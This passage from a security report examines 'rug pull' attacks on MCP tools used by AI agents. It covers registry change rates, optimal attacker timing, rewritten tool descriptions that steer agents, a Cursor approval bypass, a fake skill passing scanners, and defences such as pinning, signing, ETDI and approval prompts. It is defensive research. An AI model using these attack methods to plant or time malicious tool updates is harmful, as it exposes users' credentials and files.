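| 20 | 13,352 | 2,432 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 18,208 | 258 | Fewer than 1 |

With steady growth, the best time to attack is after roughly 1/h months, where h is the monthly risk. That is about 50 months at a risk of 2%, about 10 at 10%, and one or two at 50%. A defender who raises the monthly risk from 2% to 10% therefore makes the attacker strike much earlier and cuts the expected victims from about 18,200 to 3,500, even if the attacker chooses the best moment in both cases.

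The value of h depends on the form of delay and on who is waiting. A publisher who plans to attack through a future update has nothing incriminating in the tool, so the main risks are losing the account, losing interest or losing users to a competitor. A publisher with a built-in trigger faces the same risks, plus the chance that somebody reads the code. Someone who has stolen a maintainer's account may lose it as soon as the owner notices, and so has reason to attack almost immediately.

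Waiting also has drawbacks for the attacker, who must keep a useful tool working for months or years and steals nothing during that time. If a theft could continue unnoticed, starting early might bring in more than a single large attack would later. Some malicious software does survive for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a Python package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on the public registry from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. LayerX Security's *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* found 17 more extensions linked to GhostPoster, some of which had been active for up to five years. By contrast, postmark-mcp lasted about eight days after it turned malicious. These cases are too few, and too dependent on what investigators happened to find, to give a reliable estimate of the risk.

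Attackers can also try to gain trust without first running an honest service. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) describes a group that copied an MCP server for health data from Oura rings. The group created at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look established, then submitted a malicious version to an MCP directory. Straiker, which investigated the attack, said the group had worked for months to build credibility. But the version in the directory was malicious from the start, so the delay came before users installed anything, and a careful inspection before installation could have exposed the attack.

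## How often approved tools change, and how often the change is malicious

Developers update MCP servers constantly, and nearly all the documented updates are harmless, so a defender has to find a rug pull among many ordinary changes. Four studies from 2026 measured how often registry entries, tool definitions and tool responses change, but none measured what share of the changes were malicious. The evidence on that comes mostly from security companies, which count the attacks they have detected.

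### Changes in the public registry

Developers can list their MCP servers in an official public registry. Each entry briefly describes the server and lists where clients can find it, either as a package to install or at a remote address. *Same Name, Different Server* covers the whole registry as of August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version, and for these the study compared each version's entry with the next.

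Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", which the study defines as keeping the same identifiers while the meaning or destination changed. A silent change in this sense need not be malicious or even secret. Each one came with a new version in the registry, so anyone watching the version numbers could have noticed it.

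Most of the silent changes were also minor. The study counts every edit to a server's registry description as silent, and such edits affected 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 servers in this group. The registry limits these descriptions to 100 characters, and they are separate from the tool descriptions that a client passes to the model.

The registry does not record tool definitions, so the census can't show how often tools gained new powers or changed their behaviour. A server's tools may have done either even if its registry entry stayed the same.

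Of the multi-version servers, 370 (the 4.2% mentioned earlier) moved to a different host while keeping their registry name, which is the change that most resembles a rug pull. The share among remote servers must be higher, because many servers have no remote address to change. The study assumes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but a developer switching hosting companies looks the same in the registry as an attacker who has taken over the entry.

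An attacker can also take over a server without changing its address. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found some on expired domains. The 370 moves would not include a takeover of such a domain, because the registry entry would stay the same.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. This figure leaves out every server that never changed, so the study overstates its result when it concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. The figure also has little relevance to a user who installs a server months after its release, when the early corrections are over.

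### Which entries change most

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Of the servers that appeared in enough snapshots, 24.8% changed their entry at least once. This is close to the census result, in which 21% of all 21,643 servers had changed. The census figure of 51.1% differs because it excludes servers with a single version.

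The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all the changes, which makes it easy to overestimate how quickly an audit goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change struck a server at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share of servers that changed was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. In that time, 3.3% changed their description. New servers changed most often. In the group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

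Rechecking only the servers that have changed most often in the past would save an auditor time but miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and selected the top 5%. This selection included only about 20% of the existing servers that later changed their description, and about 10% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking were also counted.

Past changes help predict future ones. Among servers present throughout, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But when Bharti drew up the first ranking, only 5% of servers had ever changed their description, so there were no past changes by which to rank the other 95%. There was also no information about new servers, which made up about half of those whose descriptions later changed.

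Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking the server whenever the hash changes. This would take about 39 checks a day for the whole registry. A weekly sweep of every entry would also cover new servers and anything else the auditor had missed, and would take about 2,700 checks a day.

Bharti also found that 747 of 18,543 verdicts from a working scanner, or 4%, were for descriptions that were no longer in the registry. In about half of these cases, the developer had changed the description after the scan. In the rest, the scanner had read an outdated copy of the registry.

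These recommendations are for people who audit registry text, and Bharti stresses that the data do not cover the live tools. An attacker who plans a delayed attack has no reason to edit the registry entry before it begins. The server would probably be among the stable three-quarters, so an auditor who concentrated on servers whose entries change often would be looking at other servers.

### Changes in the tools themselves

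Liu and colleagues also compared the tools in each server's first release with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%, leaving 45.4% unchanged.

The 515 servers in that sample averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three in the registry, so they were probably more active than most. In the registry, 861 servers state in their descriptions how many tools they have, which gives a rough indication of whether servers gain or lose tools. Bharti recorded 248 increases in these numbers and 17 decreases, so an approval that covers a whole server will tend to cover more tools over time.

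Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, a drop they attribute mainly to failed deployments after updates. A server failure isn't an attack, but an abandoned server may end up on an expired domain.

A researcher has to call a tool to find out whether its behaviour has changed. In their work on ProbeID, Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and kept every server at the same version. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation.

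The changes had ordinary causes. Three weather tools had new content to report. A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted, and by day 55 its answers were as far from the originals as the researchers' scale allowed. The other three changed after a reinstallation brought in a newer library that worded its error messages differently. The developers had allowed a range of library versions, so the library could change even when the server's version stayed the same.

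Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these seven changes, but seven is too few to show that malicious changes are rare. Even if all seven were harmless and independent of one another, the true share of malicious changes could still be as high as about a third, at 95% confidence.

### Silent changes and security weaknesses

*Same Name, Different Server* also reports a scan of the source code of 14,353 servers for signs of weak security. Among the 6,699 with more than one version, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with those without one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

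Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so tripling the odds does not quite triple the probability. For example, if 6% of servers without silent changes had such a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would imply that about 16% of servers with silent changes had one.

This association does not show that developers who make silent changes have bad intentions. Most high-severity findings concerned servers that were open to the network without proper access controls. A careless developer might leave a server open this way, but a malicious one would gain nothing from it. The researcher also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

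The study suggests that both silent changes and weaknesses are signs of an immature development process. Project size may also explain part of the link, since servers with more code had more findings and a large project probably has more releases in which its description might change. The ratio of 2.96 is not adjusted for size or age. Silent changes may still help an auditor choose which servers to examine for weaknesses, because the registry's version history is public and the source code often isn't.

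The same scan found no tool poisoning. The study puts the upper limit at 0.027% of servers, assuming the scanner had tool definitions to read for all 14,353. It recovered definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, which raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scanner searched for known patterns, so it could have missed hidden instructions in unfamiliar wording.

### What the detected attacks have in common

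Between July and October 2026, OX analysed 542,207 software components from npm, the Python Package Index, MCP servers and agent skills. It published the results in November in a report called *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% were malicious in the first version that OX observed.

The 82% can only refer to components that OX had flagged, but it is unclear whether these were only MCP servers or components of all four kinds. The article also states that 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where outsiders cannot verify the code. This probably refers to MCP servers, but it could mean all those in the sample or only the flagged ones. Only 36% of version records in the official registry list a remote address, so OX was either describing flagged servers or using a different collection. OX sells security products and has a commercial interest in how serious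 these threats appear.

Taken at face value, the 82% figure means that attacks after a clean version are a minority of detected cases. Other counts support this. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes an audit by Koi of 2,857 skills in a marketplace for AI agents. Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 used a false requirement to install another program first, which made them dangerous from the day they appeared.

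These counts give a lot of weight to attackers who publish in bulk, because each disposable package counts as one case, the same as a malicious update to a popular tool. The security company Sonatype identified more than 450,000 new malicious open-source components in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) explains that attackers released them in large batches and quickly replaced any that registries removed.

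A small share of cases could still cause a large share of the harm. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although, as with postmark-mcp, downloads are not the same as victims.

The 82% may also be too high because it depends on when OX first observed each tool. A tool like postmark-mcp, which began clean, would look malicious from the start if OX first observed it after it turned malicious and did not recover the older versions.

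Detection can make the figure too high or too low. A delayed attack leaves little or nothing to find until it starts. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a harmless fake skill. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. AIR could then have released a malicious update to the skill.

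Once a malicious update is out, however, investigators can compare it with earlier clean releases, which a new package doesn't have, and there are often many users who may notice a problem. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes an attack on MemOS, a popular memory system for AI agents. The malicious versions of its npm plugin came from an account that had published legitimate releases, but the security company Socket noticed that they had skipped the project's usual build process.

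A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 18% of detected malicious tools had a clean version first, and let r be the chance of detecting such a tool relative to one that was malicious from the start. The share of all malicious tools that began clean is then:

(0.18 / r) / (0.18 / r + 0.82)

| Chance of detecting a tool that began clean, relative to one that did not | Share of all malicious tools that began clean |
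|---|---|
| Twice as high | 10% |
| The same | 18% |
| Half as high | 31% |
| One fifth as high | 52% |
| One tenth as high | 69% |

Nobody has measured r. It is probably quite high for popular tools whose malicious update has already been released, and close to zero for tools whose publishers are still waiting to release one. The 82% is therefore reasonable evidence about attacks that defenders currently find, but not about how many apparently harmless tools will turn malicious later.

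### How many false alarms precede a real one

The number of false alarms depends on how rare malicious changes are. Let m be the share of changes that are malicious, d the chance that a check flags a malicious change and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. The average number of false alarms for each true one is:

(1 − m) × f / (m × d)

If one change in 10,000 is malicious, a client that flags every change will raise 9,999 false alarms for each real attack. The program that Shi and colleagues used to compare tools' descriptions with their code caught 97.5% of mismatches and wrongly flagged 3.9% of tools with accurate descriptions. A check that separated malicious changes from harmless ones equally well would raise about 400 false alarms for each attack it caught. This estimate is optimistic because attackers, unlike careless documentation writers, try to avoid detection.

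| Assumed share of malicious changes | False alarms per attack if the client flags every change | False alarms per attack with the more selective check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | About 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | About 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | About 400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | About 4,000 |

The shares in the first column are assumptions, and the existing evidence barely narrows them. Ameur and colleagues reported no malicious updates among the 1,197 schema changes they collected. Even if they had investigated every change, and the changes were independent, that result would still be compatible with one in 400 changes being malicious.

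A company that uses 50 servers would see about 22 changes a month if its servers changed at the daily rate that Bharti measured for registry entries. If one change in 10,000 were malicious, an average of 38 years would pass between attacks. The more selective check would cut false alarms to about one a month, few enough to investigate, but it would not make real attacks any more frequent. Among 1,000 such companies, each with different servers, an attack would occur about every two weeks. Companies that shared their findings could therefore learn from attacks that any one of them would probably never see.

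Malicious changes don't arrive at a steady rate, however. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* describes a night in May 2026 when an attacker published malicious versions of 170 npm packages. For a company that relied on those packages, the chance that an update was malicious was far above the yearly average that night. A company that learns of such a campaign can delay its updates until investigators have identified the affected versions.

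An alert about a non-malicious change can still be useful to an operator, because the change could break the agent's work. Liu and colleagues simulated ordinary updates to MCP servers and found that GPT-5.4 performed 13.7% worse on its tasks afterwards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed 14.4% worse.

A client can also raise fewer alarms by focusing on the most suspicious kinds of change. In the census, moves to a different host made up 441 of 16,627 recorded changes, or 2.7%. Suppose one change in 10,000 is malicious and a fifth of the malicious ones involve such a move. About one move in 1,300 would then be malicious, so a client that flagged only moves would raise far fewer false alarms for each attack it caught, but it would miss the other four-fifths of the attacks.

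## Pinning, signing and asking for approval again

A client can recognise a changed tool only if it has kept a record of the one the user approved. Pinning means recording a version number or a hash at approval and then refusing or flagging anything that differs. Signing adds evidence of who wrote the new definition. Together they can stop a rewritten definition from taking effect unnoticed, but they cannot verify code on a remote server, and they often leave a busy user to decide whether to approve the change.

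### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a string beginning with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a client that stores the hash of an approved definition can later check whether the text has changed. It should also store the text, because comparing hashes shows only that the definition changed, not which part.

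To sign a tool's definition, the provider computes a digital signature from the definition and a private key, which it keeps secret. The provider publishes the matching public key, and anyone can use it to check the signature against the definition. The check fails if even one character of the definition has changed since it was signed.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the text. An attacker can create a new pair of keys in seconds and sign anything with it. For this reason, the signature checker described in Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* has separate verdicts for an invalid signature and for a valid one from a publisher the user has not chosen to trust.

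### ETDI's procedure

ETDI, the security extension that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, combines signatures, hashes and new requests for approval. Providers would sign definitions that include a version number and a list of permissions, which standard MCP definitions lack. When the client first meets a tool or receives an update, it follows these steps:

1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
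2. It looks for a record of an earlier approval. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number matches the record, it compares the hash of the definition with the stored hash. If they differ, it logs possible tampering and asks the user again.
4. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning and lets a policy decide whether to accept the tool.
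6. It stores the accepted version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

The signature prevents someone who breaks into the server or buys its expired domain from passing off an altered definition as genuine, unless they also have the private key. But a malicious provider, or someone who steals the key, can sign a malicious version. The user's protection against them depends on the comparison with the approved definition and the new request for approval.

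The provider sets the version number, so the client can't rely on it alone. A provider might add the `folder` argument to Daily Wallpaper and still call it version 1.0. The client can detect the change because the new definition's hash won't match the stored hash. This helps only if the client withholds the tool until the user has answered the new approval request.

The fifth step has a weakness in Bhatt and colleagues' simplified code, where the client compares hashes only when the version numbers match. If the policy accepts a lower number, the client stores that version as the approved one without requesting approval. An older release may have faults that the provider has since fixed, or less safe defaults, as GitHub's server had before version 1.4. A malicious provider could also give new content a low number. A safer client would request approval for every difference, whether the version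 number goes up or down.

The public key must also come from a trustworthy place. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including it with the AI application or publishing it in a trusted registry. If the client accepted whatever key the MCP server offered, an attacker who had taken over the server could supply a new one. Another version of ETDI uses OAuth, a standard way of giving applications limited access to online accounts. In this version, a separate identity provider vouches for each tool and can revoke the tool's credentials if someone reports them stolen.

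### ETDI and Daily Wallpaper

Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a way to prevent rug pulls, and their own example of one is a tool called Daily Wallpaper. In it, the attacker changes only the code and leaves the tool labelled version 1.0. If the declared permissions and the rest of the definition also stay the same, the signature is still valid and the version and hash still match. The client then runs the tool without asking for approval again, and the tool uploads the user's documents.

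The table applies the procedure to several versions of the attack:

| Change to Daily Wallpaper | Is the signature valid? | Does the hash differ? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds `folder` and keeps the label 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Asks the user |
| A thief with the provider's key adds `folder` | Yes | Yes | Asks the user |
| An intruder without the key adds `folder` | No | Not compared | Rejects the tool |
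| The provider changes only the code | Yes | No | Runs the tool |
| An intruder changes only the code and keeps supplying the signed definition | Yes | No | Runs the tool |

In the last row, the intruder never needs the private key, because the old signature still fits the old definition.

Bhatt and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and suggest that the definition include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the code accepts and the responses it returns. Any change to the contract would then change the definition and trigger a new request for approval. But the contract is also just a description of an interface, and the provider can make the code search the Documents folder without changing any request or response. The contract's hash would then also stay the same.

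The project's documentation, published by ETDI, also says that the hash should "ideally" cover the tool's code. This would work for a package on the user's computer, because the client can hash the files before running them and notice any change. Bernstein's checker does something similar when it compares a server's bundled files with a signed hash. For a remote server, the client would have to trust the operator. The design plan for Assay, a project that records decisions about tool calls, says that the hash of a definition identifies what somebody reviewed and adds no "implementation truth".

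The best reply in ETDI's documentation is that a tool should remain bound by the permissions the user approved even if the provider changes its code, so a tool approved for reading could not start writing. The principle is sound wherever an independent program checks each action. An email service, for example, can refuse to delete messages if the user has granted only permission to read them. But a local program can open a file without presenting an OAuth credential. To protect the user in the Daily Wallpaper story, something on the computer itself would have to keep the tool out of the Documents folder.

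Permissions also don't stop an attack that stays within them. Daily Wallpaper could still display its fake bank message, and postmark-mcp needed only permission to send email. ETDI can therefore prevent rug pulls that alter the signed definition, and perhaps those that alter local code, but the claim that it prevents rug pulls in general is too strong.

### What clients did in September 2026

ETDI is a proposal, and most existing software does much less. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products at the end of September 2026 to see what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens. They built a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session, removing a restriction on which files it could read and adding an argument for a web address, while keeping its name and description the same. They tested four products against this server, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation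 for the other three.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript development kit | Test and source code | It uses the new definition and compares nothing |
| MCP's Python development kit | Test and source code | It uses the new definition and compares nothing |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Test and source code | It uses the new definition, but an optional check can report the change |
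| VS Code | Source code | The approval survives because it depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | It refreshes the tool list, and its rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | It gives no warning because it checks only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again. For the development kits, this is partly because other developers build them into applications, so the kits have no users of their own to ask. But those developers may not realise that the kit leaves the comparison to them.

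Vercel's optional check needs little code to compare tools with their approved versions. According to the source code of version 7.0.19, as reproduced by Socket, it hashes each tool's description, input schema and title, then lists the tools that were added, removed or changed. It sorts the fields first so that a change in their order does not cause an alarm. The check leaves out annotations, so it would not report that a tool had lost its read-only mark. The application's developer must switch it on, store the approved hashes and decide what to do about a difference.

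mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs and Snyk, once offered a check by default. OffSecML, a wiki of security tools, describes its "Tool Pinning" as a way to prevent rug pulls by detecting changes to tools. In fact, the scanner hashed only the description. It could have caught the rewritten trivia tool in the WhatsApp demonstration but not the new `folder` argument in Daily Wallpaper. It also used MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can construct two texts with the same hash. The developers removed the feature altogether in version 0.4.6.

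Developers can also keep new definitions from reaching the model. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduces a program that turns a server's tool definitions into static ones, which become part of the application. If the server later changes a description, the model doesn't see it, so the new text can't steer the agent. A call may fail if the server has stopped accepting the old arguments, and the code behind the tool can still change.

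An organisation can make the comparison on its own network. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends a gateway, a program through which all traffic to remote servers passes. The gateway hashes each tool's name, description and schema at approval and checks every later tool list against those hashes. This covers every application in the organisation, however each one handles approval, but misses local servers on employees' laptops because they exchange no network traffic with the client.

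### Changes to the protocol

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not close the gap. Its list of changes includes no hash or signature for tool definitions and no requirement to ask users for approval again. The release recommends that servers list their tools in a consistent order, which makes comparison slightly easier, though the stated purpose is to help clients store and reuse the list. Storing the list does not pin the definitions, because the client fetches new ones when a lifetime set by the server expires and may use them without comparing them with the old ones.

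The same release requires a client to tie its stored credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. The client must not use them with another authorisation server, and must register again if the server changes. The protocol has no such rule for approvals, so a client can apply an existing approval to a different tool definition.

Developers have proposed similar protection for definitions. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes SEP-1766, which would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, and the July list of changes does not mention it. In August, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed an additional security layer with signed messages and signed tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet standards body, so developers of MCP software do not have to follow it.

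A published hash would save clients some work and help reviewers identify the exact definition they had examined. It would add little protection by itself, because the client can already hash the definition it receives. A malicious server would publish the correct hash of its new definition, and the user would still depend on the client to compare that hash with the old one.

### An approval tied to a name

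Cursor asks the user to approve an MCP server before starting it for the first time. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor then compared only the name, so it trusted any later entry with the same name in the project's configuration file. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how a member of a shared project could exploit this. The attacker adds a server entry with a harmless command, waits for a colleague to approve it, then replaces the command with a malicious one. Cursor runs the new command every time the colleague opens the project, without showing a warning.

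The attack's command runs when Cursor starts the server, before the agent has chosen any tool. The language model is not involved, so a model that resists malicious instructions offers no protection.

The attacker must already be able to change the shared project or write files on the victim's computer, according to the official record of the flaw, CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). The record gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10. A US government assessment from 4 August 2025 lists no exploitation.

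Cursor's developers released a fix, version 1.3, on 29 July 2025, 13 days after Check Point's report. Charikov and colleagues tested it and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. This is the strictest form of pinning, and it suits configuration files because people seldom edit them.

The fix protects the entry but not the software that the entry starts. If the entry runs the latest version of a package, a malicious release does not change the entry, so Cursor does not ask for approval again. Many users of postmark-mcp would have been in this position. The fix also does not cover tool definitions, which the server sends after it starts.

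### How often each rule asks

Ameur and colleagues applied different rules to the same 604 releases of 39 local servers, covering 21 months, and compared how many approval requests each rule would produce. They counted one request for each changed tool that would need a new approval. Each rule would also produce requests for the 907 tools that developers added to existing servers.

| Rule | When it asks about an existing tool | Questions about existing tools | Total with new tools |
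|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Pin the input schema | The schema changes | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | The schema gives the agent new authority, or the check is inconclusive | 645 | 1,552 |
| Compatibility | An old call might stop working | 617 | 1,524 |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule prompt the user for approval almost equally often, but the prompts from SchemaCaps have more to do with security. The compatibility rule prompts the user when an update may break the agent's existing calls, which is more often a nuisance than a danger. It silently accepts all 412 compatible updates that widened a schema, while SchemaCaps prompts the user about every one of them.

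Much of that saving comes from not prompting the user about harmless restrictions. A rule that prompts whenever the new schema accepts a call that the old one rejected would have prompted 693 times. This rule is easier to program than SchemaCaps, but it misses the effects of omitted arguments and changed defaults. In this sample, it accepted, without prompting, 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have flagged to the user. SchemaCaps classified 7 of them as adding authority and could not classify the other 15.

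The largest difference in the table, between 2,004 and 1,197, comes from 807 changes that affected only descriptions or titles. These changes matter because a rewritten description can be enough to take over an agent. Asking about them would add 807 questions to the 645 from SchemaCaps, giving about 1,450, still fewer than full pinning. A client that also asked about new descriptions whenever a schema had narrowed would ask somewhat more often. Alternatively, the client could keep giving the model the approved description and ask nothing.

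The number of questions depends heavily on which servers a person uses. Full pinning would have produced 109 questions over 337 updates to official servers, about one for every three updates, and 1,895 questions over 228 updates to popular servers from other developers, more than eight per update. A user with ten servers that matched the sample's average would be asked about existing tools roughly 24 times a month under full pinning and about 8 times under SchemaCaps. These figures are probably too low for servers with frequent releases, because the sample included at most 20 releases of each server.

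A client could interrupt users less by asking once per update instead of once per tool. When the developers of the phone-automation server added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, the user would have seen one request instead of 37. The sample contained 565 updates, so under this approach no rule could have interrupted a user more than 565 times. However, the requests would be longer, and the user could miss one serious change among 36 repetitive ones.

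Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the 645 approval requests a user would consider unnecessary, but their artificial test gives some indication. Pinning requested approval for all 270 changes that added no authority. SchemaCaps did so for 123 of them (46%), mostly because it treats uncertain cases as dangerous.

### Approval fatigue

All these rules assume that someone reads the approval request. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval as the primary and often the only defence against harmful actions by agents. Yet people who see the same request many times tend to accept it by habit, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

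The direct evidence for MCP is thin. Nearly half of the people Song and colleagues interviewed admitted to this habit, but they were a small group describing their own behaviour. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, report that users sometimes accept several tool calls automatically, without checking definitions, inputs or outputs, but they give no figures. Neither study measured how people respond to a request to approve a changed tool. Users might pay more attention to such a request than to a routine one because it is rarer.

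Ameur and colleagues write that the 645 questions their method produced in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping" and that a study with real users remains to be done. Bhatt and colleagues warn that requests must balance security with ease of use, and that users may struggle with complex permission policies.

A simple model can show what is at stake. Let c be the share of attacks that a rule asks about, e the chance that the user examines the request and r the chance that they recognise the attack when they do. The share of attacks the user stops is:

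c × e × r

Suppose that full pinning covers every attack that changes a definition, but its users examine only one request in five and recognise half the attacks they examine. They would stop 10% of attacks (1 × 0.2 × 0.5). If SchemaCaps covers only half of these attacks, because the other half change only descriptions, its users must examine more than two requests in five to do better. A rule that asks for approval less often is an improvement only if the share of requests users examine grows by a larger factor than coverage shrinks, and nobody has measured either.

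The value of r probably depends on what the request contains. A dialog that shows only a notice that a tool has changed gives the user little to judge. Showing the old and new text side by side would make an added instruction about the user's email easier to notice. Even so, a user who sees a new `folder` argument cannot tell whether the developer added it for convenience or for theft. Users may also reject a legitimate request, as many of Maddock's did.

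It may help to ask someone else for approval. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a lock file that lists a hash for every tool, prompt and resource a server offers. Developers store this file with their project's code, so when a definition changes, the difference appears for review alongside other changes to the project. They can then compare it with the earlier version as part of their normal work, instead of dismissing a dialog that interrupts another task. This suits a company with a development team better than a person using a chatbot at home.

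An organisation can also have one trained reviewer answer approval requests for everyone. The reviewer must see the same tool definitions as the employees, and the clients must block anything the reviewer has not approved. The reviewer still has to check the many harmless changes described earlier, and any mistake affects everyone.

### A fixed version with changing code

For local servers, the usual advice is to put an exact version number in the configuration. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* calls this the smallest step that improves on always running the latest release. A new version then has no effect until somebody changes the number, preferably after reading the changes. Pinning would have protected anyone running a clean version of postmark-mcp.

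However, the version number may not determine all the code that runs. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that a server in the company's lab had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Nobody had changed its configuration, which named one exact release. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

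The cause was the way the AI assistant started the server, using a launcher called uvx that downloads a Python package and runs it in one step. The project included a lock file with an exact version and hash for each library, but uvx used the package's looser list of requirements instead, which allowed a range of versions. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it selected about 60 libraries afresh from the public registry.

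In one week, the assistant started one server 162 times. Most starts reused an environment that the launcher had already built, but the launcher's store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. Each rebuild could have brought in a malicious library under the approved version number.

The servers on the workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, and a malicious library would have run with their credentials.

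Corelight also examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched libraries from a public registry, either at every start or whenever somebody installed or rebuilt the server. Lagermann said every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server. The sample is small and not random, but the problem is unlikely to be confined to Corelight's lab because it is caused by a common way of starting MCP servers.

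ETDI's comparison would not have detected any of this, because the server's definition and version number stayed the same while a third of its packages changed. To pin the code, a user must lock the whole set of packages and start the server in a way that uses the locked set.

### Freezing the code and patching it

Corelight pinned five servers to exact versions of their source code, installed each once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copies directly. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the list of installed packages always matched the one recorded on the first day.

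A frozen server also keeps its old faults. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have installed that day, and some of them mattered for security. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit computers that don't have it. An organisation that freezes its servers and then neglects them lowers the risk of a malicious update, but faces a growing risk of attack through known weaknesses.

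Rebuilding less often lowers an organisation's chance of installing a malicious release, but it can also leave a serious flaw unpatched for weeks. Help Net Security notes that hijacked releases may be available for only minutes or hours before the registry removes them. If one stays up for six hours, a launcher that rebuilds a server every 48 hours, at a time unrelated to the attack, has a one in eight chance of installing it. The chance falls to about 3.6% with a weekly rebuild and 0.8% with a monthly one.

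Lagermann avoids a fixed choice between the two by keeping the code frozen until there is a specific reason to replace it. Every night he checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities, and if he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records the change. This takes regular work, and the check must cover the libraries too, or it will miss many of the faults that matter.

### Waiting before installing a release

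An organisation can also refuse to install any release until it has been public for a set time, such as a week. This delay relies on somebody else finding the malicious code first, and it works well against brief attacks. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, reached MCP-themed packages on the Python Package Index and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants. Even a one-day wait would protect users from a hijacked release that the registry removed within hours.

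The delay protects users only if it is longer than the time an attack goes unnoticed. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was available for about eight days, so a user with a seven-day wait could have installed it just before it disappeared, but a 14-day wait would have kept them safe. No practical delay would have helped against attacks that went unnoticed for years, such as the NuGet packages.

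Some companies could still discover attacks if everyone waited to install new releases, because they examine releases automatically and do not need victims to alert them. Such companies discovered the attack in several of the known cases, including postmark-mcp. A general waiting period would give them more time, but it would lose the warnings that come from early users.

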